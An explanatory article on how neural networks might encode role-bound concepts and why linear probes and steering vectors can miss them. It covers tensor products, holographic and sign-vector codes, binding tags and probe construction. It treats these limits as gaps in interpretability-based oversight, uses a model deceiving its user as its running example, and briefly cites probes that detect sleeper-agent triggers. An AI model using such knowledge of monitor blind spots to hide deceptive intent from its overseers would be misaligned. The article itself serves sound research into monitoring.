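# Limits of linear probing and steering for compositionally bound concepts

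## What is a bound concept, and what do probes and steering vectors assume about it?

A neural network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes with those. Researchers have found many human concepts in these numbers, and some hope to oversee AI systems by reading or changing the concepts directly. This approach, concept-level oversight, has difficulty with facts that depend on how concepts are related. For example, "the model plans to deceive the user" involves the same concepts as "the user plans to deceive the model". The two differ only in who deceives whom, which a safety team would want to know. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) use this pair in *A Bag of Concepts?* to argue that most safety-relevant statements are relational in the same way. They don't count how many are, but other examples are easy to find, such as who gave an order, whose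 password it is, and which of two files is the backup.

A *role* is a place in a structure, such as the agent (the one who acts) or the patient (the one acted on), and a *filler* is whatever occupies it. *Binding* means recording which items belong together, here that the model is the agent of "deceive" and the user is its patient. A *bound concept* is a concept plus its attachment, such as "user as the one deceived" rather than just "user". A *bag of concepts* is a representation that lists the concepts present but not their attachments. The deception sentences are a *role-swapped pair*, which means two inputs with the same concepts in opposite roles.

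The lists of numbers are called *activations*. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own activation at each layer. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models Dawlah and colleagues studied, has 64 layers to choose from, and each activation has 5,120 entries.

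### Reading a concept and adding one

A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a way to see what the middle of a network is doing. To train one, a researcher runs the model over labelled texts, saves the activation h at a chosen layer and position, and adjusts the weights w and a constant b until this formula predicts the labels well:

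ŷ = g(w · h + b)

The function g turns the sum into a probability. The model stays fixed throughout, and the result is the probe's accuracy on texts it was not trained on.

Researchers use a weighted sum, even though a more flexible classifier usually scores higher, because the higher score may reflect the classifier more than the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They gave the inputs random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and subtracted the probe's accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tended to do well by this measure and nonlinear ones badly. The check suits properties of single words, but Belinkov finds it less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as who deceives whom.

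A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to activations while the model runs, to make a concept or behaviour stronger or weaker. The common recipe is a difference of means:

v = mean(h when the behaviour is present) − mean(h when it is absent)

The model then continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a refusal vector built this way from prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers. Moving activations along that vector strongly changes how often the model refuses. Dawlah and colleagues apply the same method to roles. They average the activations for an entity when it is the agent, subtract the average when it is the patient, and treat the result as a candidate role direction for that entity. However the vector is built, it does not depend on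 the sentence the model is processing when the vector is added.

### The picture behind both tools

Probing and steering make sense together under the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that a network encodes each concept as a direction and that an activation is a sum of such directions:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i and aᵢ is the amount of it present, usually zero. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) explain in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* why this makes aᵢ easy to read. If the directions have length one and are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of h with vᵢ is close to aᵢ, because the other terms contribute almost nothing. A probe whose weights point along vᵢ computes this dot product. Adding αvᵢ to h raises aᵢ by α and leaves the other amounts roughly unchanged, which is the goal of steering.

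*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) depend on the same assumption. An SAE is a separate network trained to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which lets researchers look for concepts without naming them in advance.

Researchers still dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, that some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all of them are. Barez and colleagues count the success of probes, steering and SAEs as support for the weak version, list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, and call the hypothesis a useful approximation. That may be enough for steering, which according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026) only requires that adding a vector has a predictable effect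 at some places in the network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. For binding, the most important ambiguity is what counts as a concept.

### What a plain sum loses

Suppose first that the concepts are just the ones in the bag. Then the two deception sentences have these codes:

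h₁ = v(model) + v(user) + v(plan) + v(deceive)

h₂ = v(user) + v(model) + v(plan) + v(deceive)

The order of addition doesn't change the sum, so h₁ = h₂. Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point with the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

The two sentences have identical representations, so any probe, linear or not, must produce the same output for both. Its accuracy is therefore 50% on a balanced set of role-swapped pairs. Adding a steering vector has no effect either, because the difference of means between "the model deceives" and "the user deceives" is h₁ − h₂, which is zero.

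A real transformer receives information about word order along with the words, so the two sentences will produce different activations. But that difference might reflect only which noun came first, and a probe trained on active sentences would then appear to have found the agent. Passive sentences expose the mistake, since in "the user is deceived by the model" the user comes first but is still the patient. Dawlah and colleagues therefore cross role with position in their test set, so that each entity appears as agent and as patient, both early and late in the sentence. They repeat this pattern over four kinds of sentence construction, using 2,400 sentences for each model. Averaging over position cancels the effect of word order and leaves the effect of role.

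The other solution is to treat the role as part of the concept. The formula allows one direction for "model as deceiver" and another for "user as deceived". A linear probe can then distinguish the two members of the deception pair, so the hypothesis still holds, but problems arise when there is more than one fact to record.

### An older argument about structure

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn examined this repair and rejected it. They argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, and for the "Classical" view that thoughts are built from symbols as sentences are built from words. They consider a network that represents "John loves Mary" as the feature set {+John-subject; +loves; +Mary-object}. This works for one fact but fails for two. If John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally,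 the set contains John and Bill as subjects, Mary and Sally as objects, and both loving and hating. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary produces the same set, because the feature for Mary as object doesn't indicate whether she is loved or hated.

One can enrich the features again, with one feature for being the agent who loves Mary, another for being the agent who hates Sally, and so on. This separates the two beliefs but requires many more features. With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, marking every noun as agent or patient takes 2,000 features, while having a separate feature for every combination of agent, verb and patient takes 100 million. Fodor and Pylyshyn estimate that a natural language would need on the order of as many features as it has sentences. Even then, they add in a footnote, the scheme cannot distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill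 hates Sally because John loves Mary".

Their wider argument was about systematicity. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If "John-subject" and "John-object" are unrelated primitives that share only their spelling, there is no reason why someone who can think one of these thoughts should be able to think the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves less about networks than readers sometimes think. They granted that a network can implement a machine with structured symbols, but denied that it could have such symbols and still be connectionist at the level of concepts. They also wrote that nobody had indicated how else to get the effect of structured symbols. Smolensky soon offered a serious answer with tensor products, which combine a role vector with a filler vector. The counting argument has held up better. A network can hold more directions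 than it has dimensions if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, which weakens the objection. But if every combination has its own unrelated direction, the network has to learn each one separately, and there is no reason to expect a probe trained on some combinations to work on the rest.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) revived the question for modern networks, using the term from neuroscience. It divides the binding problem into three tasks: separating raw input into entities, keeping each entity's features separate from the others' inside the network, and combining entities to make new inferences. Concept-level oversight depends most on the second task. For example, a network with features for colour and for shape can represent one piece of fruit without ambiguity. But if it is shown two, an activation containing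 red, green, apple and pear could mean that the apple is red and the pear green, or the other way round. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe, and Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of neural networks, had pointed out a simple form of it by 1961.

Greff and colleagues also claimed that existing networks could not bind information dynamically and flexibly, and that this was the underlying cause of their poor generalisation. That claim looks too strong for today's language models. When Dawlah and colleagues gave models a sentence about, say, a doctor treating a nurse and then asked who did the treating, Gemma-3-27B-IT favoured the right participant in 99 per cent of cases, and Qwen3.6-27B in 79 per cent. These sentences are short and have only two participants, but the models are somehow binding participants to roles. The scores don't show what form that binding takes inside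 the model, or whether a probe can read it or a steering vector can change it.

### Three questions to keep apart

An activation contains the binding if it varies with who has which role when vocabulary and word order don't reveal the answer. A correct answer shows that the model works out the binding at some point during its run, but a monitor usually reads only one layer and one position, and the binding may not be there. A transformer can leave the relevant information spread over several tokens and combine it only when a question requires it.

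A linear probe, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, can miss information that is present. Suppose one number records which noun came first (+1 for the model, −1 for the user) and another records the grammatical voice (+1 for active, −1 for passive). Their product gives the agent, with +1 when the model deceives and −1 when the user does. No linear probe gets all four combinations right, and the best gets three. So a failed linear probe does not show that the binding is absent. A probe that can multiply gets all four, but its success is hard to interpret, because the probe may be computing who deceives whom when the network never computed it. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in an activation from one that is merely computable from it. In practice this distinction is hard to make, which is a further reason to prefer simple probes.

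A probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network ignores. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it didn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the model's activations during a run. Amnesic probing deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and checks whether the model's performance drops. A drop suggests that the model relied on that part, but the lack of a drop shows little, since the model may keep the same information elsewhere. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose an activation from "the model plans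 to deceive the user" is copied into the run on "the user plans to deceive the model". If this changes which party the model names as the deceiver, something in that activation affects how the model answers questions about roles.

Whether the model uses the information a probe detects matters more for some purposes than for others. A probe used as an alarm can work on information the model never uses, as long as that information is reliably present. Barez and colleagues give the example of sleeper agents, which are models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple linear probes could identify the triggered runs almost perfectly. Those probes only had to detect whether a state was on or off, so they had no roles to confuse.

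The vector that best predicts a behaviour is often a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas collect several reports of this mismatch, which they call a predict/control discrepancy. Roles add a further problem, because steering can change what a model reports about roles without changing the representation it uses to assign them, a distinction drawn by Dawlah and colleagues. For example, steering can make "the user" a more likely answer to "who is deceiving?" while leaving the underlying binding unchanged.

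## How can one vector record which filler has which role?

A plain sum loses bindings because a concept adds the same vector whatever its role. A sum can keep them if the role changes the vector its filler adds, preferably by a rule that works for every filler, so that a network doesn't have to learn each combination separately. Smolensky (1990) proposed multiplication as the rule in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. Several later schemes are compressed versions of the same idea.

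### The tensor product

Every filler gets a vector f and every role a vector r. To bind them, one multiplies each entry of f by each entry of r. The products form a grid, the outer product f rᵀ (also written f ⊗ r), with a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r. Adding the grids for all the bindings gives the *tensor product representation* (TPR) of the structure:

E = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

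If each filler vector has 100 entries and each role vector has 10, E has 1,000 entries. We write E as a grid for convenience, but a network can hold the same 1,000 numbers as one long vector.

*Unbinding* means recovering the filler of a chosen role. For role j it uses an unbinding vector uⱼ, chosen so that rᵢ · uⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying E by uⱼ then removes every filler but one:

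E uⱼ = f₁(r₁ · uⱼ) + f₂(r₂ · uⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The role vectors form the columns of a matrix R. If there are as many roles as entries in a role vector, independence means that R has an inverse. Row j of the inverse is uⱼ, because the inverse times R is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the role vectors have more entries than there are roles, R still has a left inverse, whose row j can be used as uⱼ. The fillers don't have to be independent.

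For example, let the fillers be doctor = (1, 0) and nurse = (0, 1), and the roles be agent = (1, 0) and patient = (1, 1). The role vectors are linearly independent but not perpendicular, so the unbinding vectors differ from them. The agent's unbinding vector must have a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1), and only (1, −1) meets both conditions. The patient's unbinding vector is (0, 1). In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

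| | The doctor treats the nurse | The nurse treats the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's grid | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 1 0 |
| Patient's grid | 0 0 / 1 1 | 1 1 / 0 0 |
| Sum, E | 1 0 / 1 1 | 1 1 / 1 0 |
| E times (1, −1): who is the agent? | (1, 0), doctor | (0, 1), nurse |
| E times (0, 1): who is the patient? | (0, 1), nurse | (1, 0), doctor |

For the first sentence, the agent's unbinding vector gives 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 from the top row and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0 from the bottom row. The result is (1, 0), the vector for the doctor. The plain sum of the fillers is (1, 1) for both sentences. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of the entries of E, which is also what a linear probe computes.

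Unbinding can also recover a role from its filler. Multiplying E on the left by the doctor's vector picks out the top row. In the first sentence, that row is (1, 0), the agent role. If the doctor treats herself, it is (2, 1), the sum of the agent and patient vectors.

### Crosstalk and repeated roles

Computing an unbinding vector takes some work because it depends on all the roles in use. A shortcut is to multiply E by the role vector itself. In "the doctor treats the nurse", multiplying by the agent vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is equal parts doctor and nurse. Multiplying by the patient vector (1, 1) gives (1, 2), which is one part doctor to two parts nurse. This leakage of other fillers into the answer is called *crosstalk*. According to Smolensky, the filler of role j leaks into the answer for role i with a relative weight of (rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ). In this example, the weight is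 1 for the agent and 1/2 for the patient. Perpendicular roles have no crosstalk because their dot product is 0.

Some crosstalk is unavoidable when there are more roles than entries in a role vector. Suppose we add an instrument role, (0, 1), which equals patient minus agent. Its unbinding vector would need a dot product of 0 with both (1, 0) and (1, 1), and only (0, 0) has that. The instrument therefore cannot be unbound exactly, and now neither can the other two roles.

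Roles leak little into one another when their vectors are random and have many dimensions. Smolensky calculated that if role vectors of length one point in random directions in N dimensions, the average leak from one role into another is about √(2 / π(N − 1)). The leaks add up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 bindings when N is 100 and 41 when N is 1,000, so this capacity grows as the square root of N. Smolensky calls the estimate very conservative because it adds the sizes of the leaks and ignores their signs. Leaks with random signs partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of the number of bindings, which makes capacity roughly proportional to N. Accuracy also declines gradually as bindings are added, whereas a memory with a separate compartment for each role works perfectly until it runs out of compartments.

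Exact unbinding is guaranteed only if each role also has just one filler. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. With one agent role and one patient role, unbinding the agent gives John plus Bill, and exchanging Mary and Sally leaves E unchanged. So multiplication alone doesn't answer their objection, and the roles have to be more specific. A role can itself be a product, such as love ⊗ agent, which makes John's binding John ⊗ love ⊗ agent. This separates the two facts as long as their verbs differ. If Bill instead loves Sally, the role love ⊗ agent has two fillers, but the sum love ⊗ John ⊗ Mary + love ⊗ Bill ⊗ Sally still records who loves whom.

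Three-way products are large. If each of 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs has its own entry, love ⊗ John ⊗ Mary has 100 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 100 million entries, as many as a separate feature for every combination would require. Vectors of 50 entries each would reduce this to 125,000, but 1,000 nouns cannot all be exactly perpendicular in 50 dimensions, so there would be crosstalk. Products still have an advantage over separate features, because multiplication produces the code for a new combination from parts the network already has.

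Nesting makes the size problem worse. In "the chef knows that the doctor treats the nurse", the filler for what the chef knows is itself a whole structure. If that structure is a grid of 1,000 entries, binding it to a 10-entry role gives 10,000 entries, and the next level gives 100,000. Smolensky also describes another method for trees, in which each leaf has a role for its path from the root, such as "left branch of the right branch". If the vectors for these paths are independent, a single linear operation extracts the entire right branch, whatever its fillers are. But the number of paths can double with each level, and independent role vectors need at least as many entries as there are paths.

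### Keeping the dimension fixed

A *vector symbolic architecture* (VSA) avoids this growth by using a binding operation whose output is the same length as each input. The field is also called hyperdimensional computing. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) suggests thinking of a VSA as a TPR projected into a smaller space while keeping some of its useful properties.

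VSAs usually give unrelated items long random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular to one another. The number of such vectors that a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension D. Compressing D² products into D numbers loses information, so unbinding gives the right filler plus noise. A *clean-up* step then compares the noisy result with a list of all known items and picks the closest, so a VSA can recover a filler only if it is on the list.

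The best-known VSA comes from Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*. It binds vectors by circular convolution, which adds up the entries of the outer product along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. For three entries, binding a to b gives:

z₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

z₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₂b₂

z₂ = a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀

Each of the nine products appears once across the three sums. To recover b, one convolves z with a* = (a₀, a₂, a₁), which is a with every entry after the first in reverse order. This works because convolving a* with a gives approximately (1, 0, 0), and convolving any vector with (1, 0, 0) leaves it unchanged. The first entry of a* convolved with a is the sum of the squares of a's entries, which is close to 1 if they are random with variance 1/D. The other entries are sums of products of unrelated numbers, which tend to cancel.

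They don't cancel completely, so there is noise even with a single pair. By Plate's variances, the noise vector is about as long as the filler. Clean-up still succeeds because the noise points in an arbitrary direction, so its dot product with any item on the list is of the order of 1/√D, compared with about 1 for the correct item. The vector a usually has an exact inverse too, but using it amplifies the noise from any other pairs in the sum. Plate therefore recommends the approximate inverse, except for a special class of vectors for which the two are identical.

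The other pairs stored in the vector are the second source of noise, and they limit how many pairs it can hold. The dimension needed is roughly proportional to the number of pairs, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of items on the list. In Plate's example, a 512-entry vector comfortably stores three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. That is about 60 bits of information in 512 numbers, so the method is an inefficient way to store data.

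Plate tested the scheme on short sentences, again using vectors with 512 entries. The code for "John saw the fish" was the sum of a vector for "see", John bound to the agent role of "see", and the fish bound to its object role. Its dot product with the code for "The fish saw John" was 0.33, where identical sentences score about 1. The shared verb, one of three equal parts, accounts for almost all of that score, so swapping the roles left the bindings with almost no similarity to the originals. "John saw the fish" was much more similar to "John saw Mark", with a dot product of 0.71.

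A sentence's vector has the same length as a word's, so a sentence can fill a role in another sentence. When Plate unbound the eater directly from the full vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", Mark scored highest at 0.27, but Paul scored 0.23 because the vectors for people shared some features. Extracting the inner sentence first and cleaning it up gave a clearer answer. Convolution also gives the same result whichever vector comes first, so with general-purpose roles "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" have the same vector. Plate's remedies are to use different role vectors for each verb, or to shuffle the two inputs differently before convolving them.

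### Signs and shuffles

Another way to shrink the outer product is to keep only its diagonal. In Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute scheme of 1998, each vector is a random string of +1s and −1s, and binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Pentti Kanerva's Binary Spatter Codes, from the same decade, do the equivalent with zeros and ones, using the exclusive-or operation. Multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. So a single pair comes back exactly, and noise arises only from other pairs. Writing ∘ for the entrywise product:

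agent ∘ (agent ∘ doctor + patient ∘ nurse) = doctor + agent ∘ patient ∘ nurse

The last term looks like a random string of signs.

With k pairs in the sum, the correct item has a dot product of about D with the result, and each wrong item has a random score of about √(kD). The highest score among m wrong items is roughly √(2kD ln m), which equals D when D = 2k ln m. Reliable recovery takes a few times that many dimensions, so the capacity is again proportional to D, apart from the logarithm. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) used this scheme to build a probe for language models, with 4,096-entry vectors for 2,996 concepts. At that size, ten pairs would produce noise of about 200 against a signal of 4,096. With 200 pairs, the noise would be about 900, and a wrong item would sometimes score highest.

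Kleyko and colleagues describe a more careful calculation, a theory that predicts how often the correct item outscores all the others. Its predictions closely matched simulations of three schemes with 256 entries and 64 items. Better decoding methods have reached up to 1.4 bits per entry, far more than in Plate's example. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) derive bounds on the dimension needed to perform a task with a given accuracy, such as deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Their bounds cover two versions of Gayler's scheme and two schemes that use sparse binary vectors.

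In nested structures, using the entrywise product to bind twice to the same role cancels the role, so the agent of the agent would have the same code as an item with no role. To prevent this, Gayler added *permutation*, a fixed shuffle of a vector's entries. Shuffles can also bind without any multiplication. Each role, such as agent or patient, has its own shuffle, and the code for a sentence is the sum of its shuffled fillers. Reversing the agent's shuffle on this sum gives the exact agent vector plus noise from the patient. This method has about the same capacity as the entrywise product.

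One can encode a sequence such as 2, 1, 7 by applying the same shuffle once to the first item, twice to the second and three times to the third. This requires only one shuffle, but items in nested lists may collide. If the second item is itself a list, its first item gets three shuffles, one for its place in the inner list and two for the inner list's place in the main list, which is the same number as the third item of the main list. Using a different shuffle for each role avoids the collision, because the result then depends on the order of the shuffles.

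A shuffle is one kind of matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss the general case, in which an ordered pair (x, y) is encoded as Ax + By. If A and B are random rotations, the vectors Avᵢ and Bvᵢ for all concepts i are nearly perpendicular to one another, so dot products with them show which concepts are in the first position and which are in the second. The two positions act like separate slots even though they share the same dimensions. Applying the matrices repeatedly gives codes for trees, since AB generally differs from BA.

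Circular convolution and entrywise products also fit this description because, for a fixed role, each multiplies the filler by a fixed matrix. For entrywise products, the matrix has the role's signs on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

### Two schemes without multiplication

The simplest alternative is a separate direction for every role-filler pair, such as one for "doctor as agent" and an unrelated one for "doctor as patient". Smolensky treats this as a special case of the tensor product. If each filler and each role is a vector with a single 1 in its own position, the outer product of a filler and a role also has a single 1, in a position reserved for that pair. Early networks often worked this way. NETtalk, a 1980s system that learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of units for each of seven letter positions, with one unit per letter in each group.

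Zhang and McCoy (2026) object to this scheme in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn did. They argue that natural language would need too many directions and that separate directions don't capture how the concepts are related.

A TPR does capture this, because the dot product of two bindings is the product of the separate similarities:

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

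So "surgeon as agent" is as similar to "doctor as agent" as "surgeon" is to "doctor". More importantly, the unbinding vector for the agent depends only on the roles, so it works for any filler, including new ones. If the directions were unrelated, each noun would need its own map, such as one from "doctor as agent" to "doctor".

The second alternative is a *binding tag* (called a binding ID in the literature), a vector that marks two tokens as belonging together without describing either. In the simplest version, "doctor", "agent", "nurse" and "patient" each have their own activation. The network adds one tag to the activations for "doctor" and "agent", and another to those for "nurse" and "patient". To find the agent, it selects the item with the same tag as "agent". Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as storing information by reference rather than by value, and warn that a tag may look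 like a feature with no meaning.

Additive tags work only while the items stay in separate vectors. Suppose the tags are s and t, and a network adds all four activations together. "The doctor treats the nurse" becomes:

(doctor + s) + (agent + s) + (nurse + t) + (patient + t)

If the nurse treats the doctor, the tags s and t swap people, but the vectors still add up to the same total. The total therefore records which people and tags are present, but not which tag belongs to which person. A transformer can avoid this by keeping each person and their tag in the activations of a different token.

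### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Numbers needed | Same filler vector in every role? | Nesting | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Filler length × role length | Yes | Yes, but each level multiplies the size | None if the roles are independent |
| Circular convolution | Roughly proportional to the pairs stored | Yes | Yes, with more noise at each level | Approximate inverse, other pairs |
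| Entrywise product | Roughly proportional to the pairs stored | Yes | Yes, with shuffles to keep levels apart | Other pairs |
| Permutation | Roughly proportional to the pairs stored | Yes | Yes, with a different shuffle for each role | Other pairs |
| Separate directions | Up to fillers × roles | No | Only with a new direction for each nested structure | Overlap between directions |
| Additive tags | One vector per item | Yes | Only with further tags | Binding lost if the vectors are summed |

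For structures without nesting, every scheme in the table except additive tags has the form h = W vec(E) + b, where vec(E) is the TPR flattened into one vector, W is a fixed matrix and b is a constant. Zhang and McCoy use this formula to test whether trained networks have such a structure. The schemes differ in W. If W keeps different structures far enough apart, one can undo it and unbind exactly, but unbinding becomes noisy if W compresses too much.

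Each activation vector in Qwen3.6-27B has 5,120 entries. An uncompressed TPR of that size could hold 512-entry fillers in ten independent roles, but another level of nesting with ten roles would need 51,200 entries. Extrapolating from Plate's example suggests that a 5,120-entry vector could store roughly 30 pairs of full-length vectors using circular convolution, whether or not the pairs are nested. These figures assume that the activation holds nothing else, but a real one also has to carry whatever the model needs to predict the next word.

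## Which bound facts can a linear probe read?

A linear probe can read many of the bound facts a monitor would look for. A tensor product code already contains the products of fillers and roles, so the probe only has to weight them. Dawlah and colleagues tried quadratic probes, which weight products of pairs of entries, because they reasoned that a probe must also multiply to recover the binding, but these facts don't require that.

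To see why, let x(a, j) be 1 if filler a is in role j and 0 if it isn't. The code for any sentence is then a sum over all possible pairs:

E = Σ x(a, j) fₐrⱼᵀ

The grids fₐrⱼᵀ are the same for every sentence, and only the x's change, so E is linear in the x's. A weighted sum of E's entries can recover any one of them:

x(a, j) = gₐ · (E uⱼ)

Here uⱼ is the unbinding vector for role j. Similarly, gₐ is the unbinding vector for filler a, with a dot product of 1 with fₐ and 0 with every other filler vector. It exists if the filler vectors are linearly independent. If there are too many fillers for them to be independent, fₐ can be used instead of gₐ, but this introduces some crosstalk.

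A linear probe can therefore read any fact that amounts to a threshold on a weighted sum of the x's. "The agent is a doctor or a surgeon" is one, with a threshold of 0.5 on the sum of two x's. "The model is the deceiver and the user is the one deceived" is another, with a threshold of 1.5. In Dawlah and colleagues' experiments, ordinary linear probes identified who had which role in 97.5 to 98.9 per cent of sentences, using only the activation at the last token. Those probes had been trained on the same pairs of people, which matters when interpreting their accuracy.

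### Building the probe from the code

Zhang and McCoy derive such a probe from their formula for an activation, h = W vec(E) + b, where vec(E) is E with its columns stacked. Reading the filler of role j takes three steps.

1. Recover the grid. W⁺(h − b) is approximately vec(E), where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one.
2. Unbind the role. E uⱼ adds up the columns of E, using the entries of uⱼ as weights. On the stacked vector, the same operation is multiplication by uⱼᵀ ⊗ I, a row of identity matrices, each scaled by one entry of uⱼ. This gives an estimate of the filler's vector.
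3. Compare the estimate with the known fillers. If the rows of a matrix F are the filler vectors, multiplying by F gives one score per filler, and the highest score wins.

All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single linear probe:

W_probe = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

b_probe = −W_probe b

Zhang and McCoy tried this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. The networks were trained to copy or reverse six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. The activations of the simplest networks have 256 entries, and the fitted grids have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The formula turns these into 20 × 256 weights for each position, the same shape as an ordinary probe.

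The first step is the delicate one, because 256 numbers cannot in general determine 4,096. It works here, probably because six positions and 20 tokens allow only 120 different bindings, so the grids that occur fill a small part of the space. Even so, a plain pseudo-inverse magnifies noise in directions that W shrinks almost to zero. Zhang and McCoy add a constant that damps those directions, tune it on a batch of 128 activations with known bindings, and report that the right setting is crucial.

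The constructed probes do nearly as well as trained ones in most cases. For the simplest recurrent networks, they are right 93 to 100 per cent of the time, against almost 100 per cent for trained probes. On sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", with 77 occupations to choose from, they read the subject from the language model Qwen3-8B with 99.7 per cent accuracy and the object with 98.3 per cent, while trained probes score 99.9 per cent on both. The gap is larger in other cases, such as ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, where the constructed subject probe scores 89.6 per cent and the trained one 99.3 per cent.

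A linear probe can read a token poorly even when the token's role is known. In a gated recurrent network that reverses its input perfectly, the trained probe identifies the first token only 58.7 per cent of the time and the constructed probe 57.3 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The activation must contain the token's identity, since the network later outputs it, but the network decodes it with nonlinear steps that a linear probe lacks. Superposition, in which more bindings share a space than it has dimensions, also makes linear reading harder.

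Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, worked in the opposite direction, from known linear probes to a factored version. They studied a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's piece or hold the opponent's, so ordinary probes learn 192 directions, one for each square and state. The factored probe maps the activation linearly to a grid B and scores square s and state c as rₛᵀB f_c, where rₛ and f_c are the square and state vectors. These vectors are fixed after training, so the score is linear in the activation.

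The directions computed from the factored probe closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. With 64 dimensions for the squares, the match is automatic because the factored probe can reproduce any set of linear probes. The match was also close with 56 dimensions, which is more informative. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself computes tensor products.

### A probe that ignores roles

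Suppose a researcher trains a probe to answer "is the doctor mentioned?" on sentences where the doctor is sometimes the agent and sometimes the patient. The correct answer is x(doctor, agent) + x(doctor, patient), and the probe can compute it by unbinding with the sum of the two unbinding vectors:

E(u_agent + u_patient) = (the agent's filler) + (the patient's filler)

The right-hand side is a bag of concepts. The activation encodes the binding, but the probe averages it out. Uneven training data can shift the probe's weights towards the more common role, especially if the training method penalises large weights, but distinguishing the roles doesn't help the probe fit the labels.

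Combining several such probes doesn't help. Separate probes for "model", "user" and "deceive" give the same three scores for both sentences of the deception pair, so no rule applied to those scores can distinguish the sentences.

Changing the labels fixes this. If the positive examples are sentences with the doctor as agent and the negative examples are the role-swapped versions, the probe can unbind with u_agent − u_patient instead. Comparing the result with the doctor's vector gives +1 if the doctor is the agent and −1 if the doctor is the patient.

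### Why a role probe can fail on new people

A probe trained on role-swapped pairs has a different weakness. Subtracting the code for "the nurse treats the doctor" from the code for "the doctor treats the nurse" leaves:

(f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

A difference-of-means probe points in this direction. The corresponding direction for a teacher and a student is (f_teacher − f_student) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient), and the dot product of the two is:

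[(f_doctor − f_nurse) · (f_teacher − f_student)] × |r_agent − r_patient|²

The second factor is always positive, so whether the probe transfers depends on the fillers. If the difference between doctors and nurses is orthogonal to the difference between teachers and students, a probe trained on the first pair gives the same score to "the teacher helps the student" and "the student helps the teacher". Its accuracy on entities it hasn't seen, called cross-filler transfer, is then at chance. If doctors and teachers share a component that nurses and students lack, such as authority, the probe transfers. If the overlap between the two differences is negative, the probe reverses the roles in the new pair.

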